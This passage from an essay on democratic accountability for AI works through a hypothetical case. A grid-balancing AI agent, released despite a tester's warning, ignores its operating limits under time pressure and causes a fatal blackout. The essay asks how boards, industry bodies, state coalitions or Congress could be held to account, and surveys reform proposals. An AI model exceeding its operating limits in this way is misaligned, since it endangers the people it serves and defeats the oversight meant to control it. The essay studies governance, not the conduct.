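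The comparison with autocracy is a stronger argument against an AI that rules than against one that can only veto decisions. Plan A, for instance, would give AIs the final say over using nuclear weapons, a decision that one American can now make alone. An AI that could block a launch but not order one would check power without governing.

Amodei supports automating tasks such as driving or writing software, but distinguishes this from government by AI. In practice, automating tasks can turn into government by AI. An official who has to approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The official still has the legal authority, but has mostly alienated it in Dahl's sense.

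In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) makes a different argument against the distinction. He says that nobody voted for companies to replace people with machines and nobody would, so a chief executive who is doing it cannot also claim to want democratic control. Polls show that most Americans want stricter rules, but not how they would vote on automation that also offered cheaper goods and better medicine. Lovely's first point is harder to dispute, because no American election or referendum has put that choice to voters.

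### A worked case: the blackout

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that balances supply and demand on electricity grids. An outside tester warns that the agent sometimes ignores its operating limits when short of time. A committee reads the warning and approves the release by three votes to one, on condition that the utilities monitor the agent. Two months later, during a heatwave, the agent overloads a line and causes a blackout across three American states and the Canadian province of Ontario, in which 60 people die.

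If a company's board committee approves a release that leads to a fatal accident, state laws may require the company to report the accident within days, but not to disclose how the committee voted. Regulators could act if the company had broken its own published safety framework, but the framework may have allowed a release with monitoring. The victims' families could sue and might obtain the tester's warning. If they won $10 million for each of the 60 deaths, the total would be $600 million, or 3 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Shareholders would bear that cost. American courts rarely make directors pay for informed decisions made in good faith, so the three committee members who voted yes would probably not be held liable. The full board could remove them, but they may make up a large part of it.

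Suppose the committee belongs to an industry body like the planned Standards Authority and certified the agent as safe. The company would probably have to report the accident to that body, which would then be judging its own certificate. The body could expel the company, but the company could go on selling. The member companies could replace the committee, but some might prefer a lenient one. Accountability would fail at the judgement stage unless a public agency supervised the body and could remove its officers, as the SEC can with FINRA's.

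**A coalition of states.** If a council of American and Chinese officials approved the agent, inspectors from both countries might learn the cause quickly. But accountability would fail after that, because there is no forum above the two governments. Only they could judge their own decision, and neither could punish the other without its consent. They could dismiss the head of their technical staff, who might take the blame for the governments' choice. Canada could protest and withhold cooperation elsewhere. American voters could remove their president, but Chinese voters have no such power.

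If Congress approved the agent by law, a recorded vote would show who supported it. Members have legal immunity for their votes, so voters would have to punish them at an election, which for a senator could be almost six years away. Voters would also be judging everything else their representatives had done. If the blackout made 3 per cent of voters switch from a member to the opponent, the member's lead would fall by 6 percentage points, and anyone who had won by 10 would keep their seat. Congress would more likely have left the approval to an agency, and voters would then have to work out whether to blame the agency, Congress or the President. Americans could hold Congress to account only slowly and weakly, and Ontario's residents could not do so at all because they have no vote.

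AI could weaken any of these chains further. If the committee had relied on another AI's finding that the agent was safe, its members could say they had followed the best advice available. A forum that could not assess that advice would struggle to decide whether they had been careless.

*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) collects American proposals that would repair some of the breaks. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would require companies to report safety incidents, have government-chosen testers check models before release, and make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. In the blackout case, the tester's warning would make it easy to prove that the developer could have foreseen the harm. Other proposals would let citizens sue to enforce safety rules, or impose default rules automatically if an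 agency missed its deadlines.

These measures need institutions with enough staff to use them. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal centre that tests AI at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs. The centre's testing is also voluntary and secret. The measures would help Americans more than anyone else. Ontario could ban the agent from its own grid, but its power lines would still connect it to the states where the failure began.
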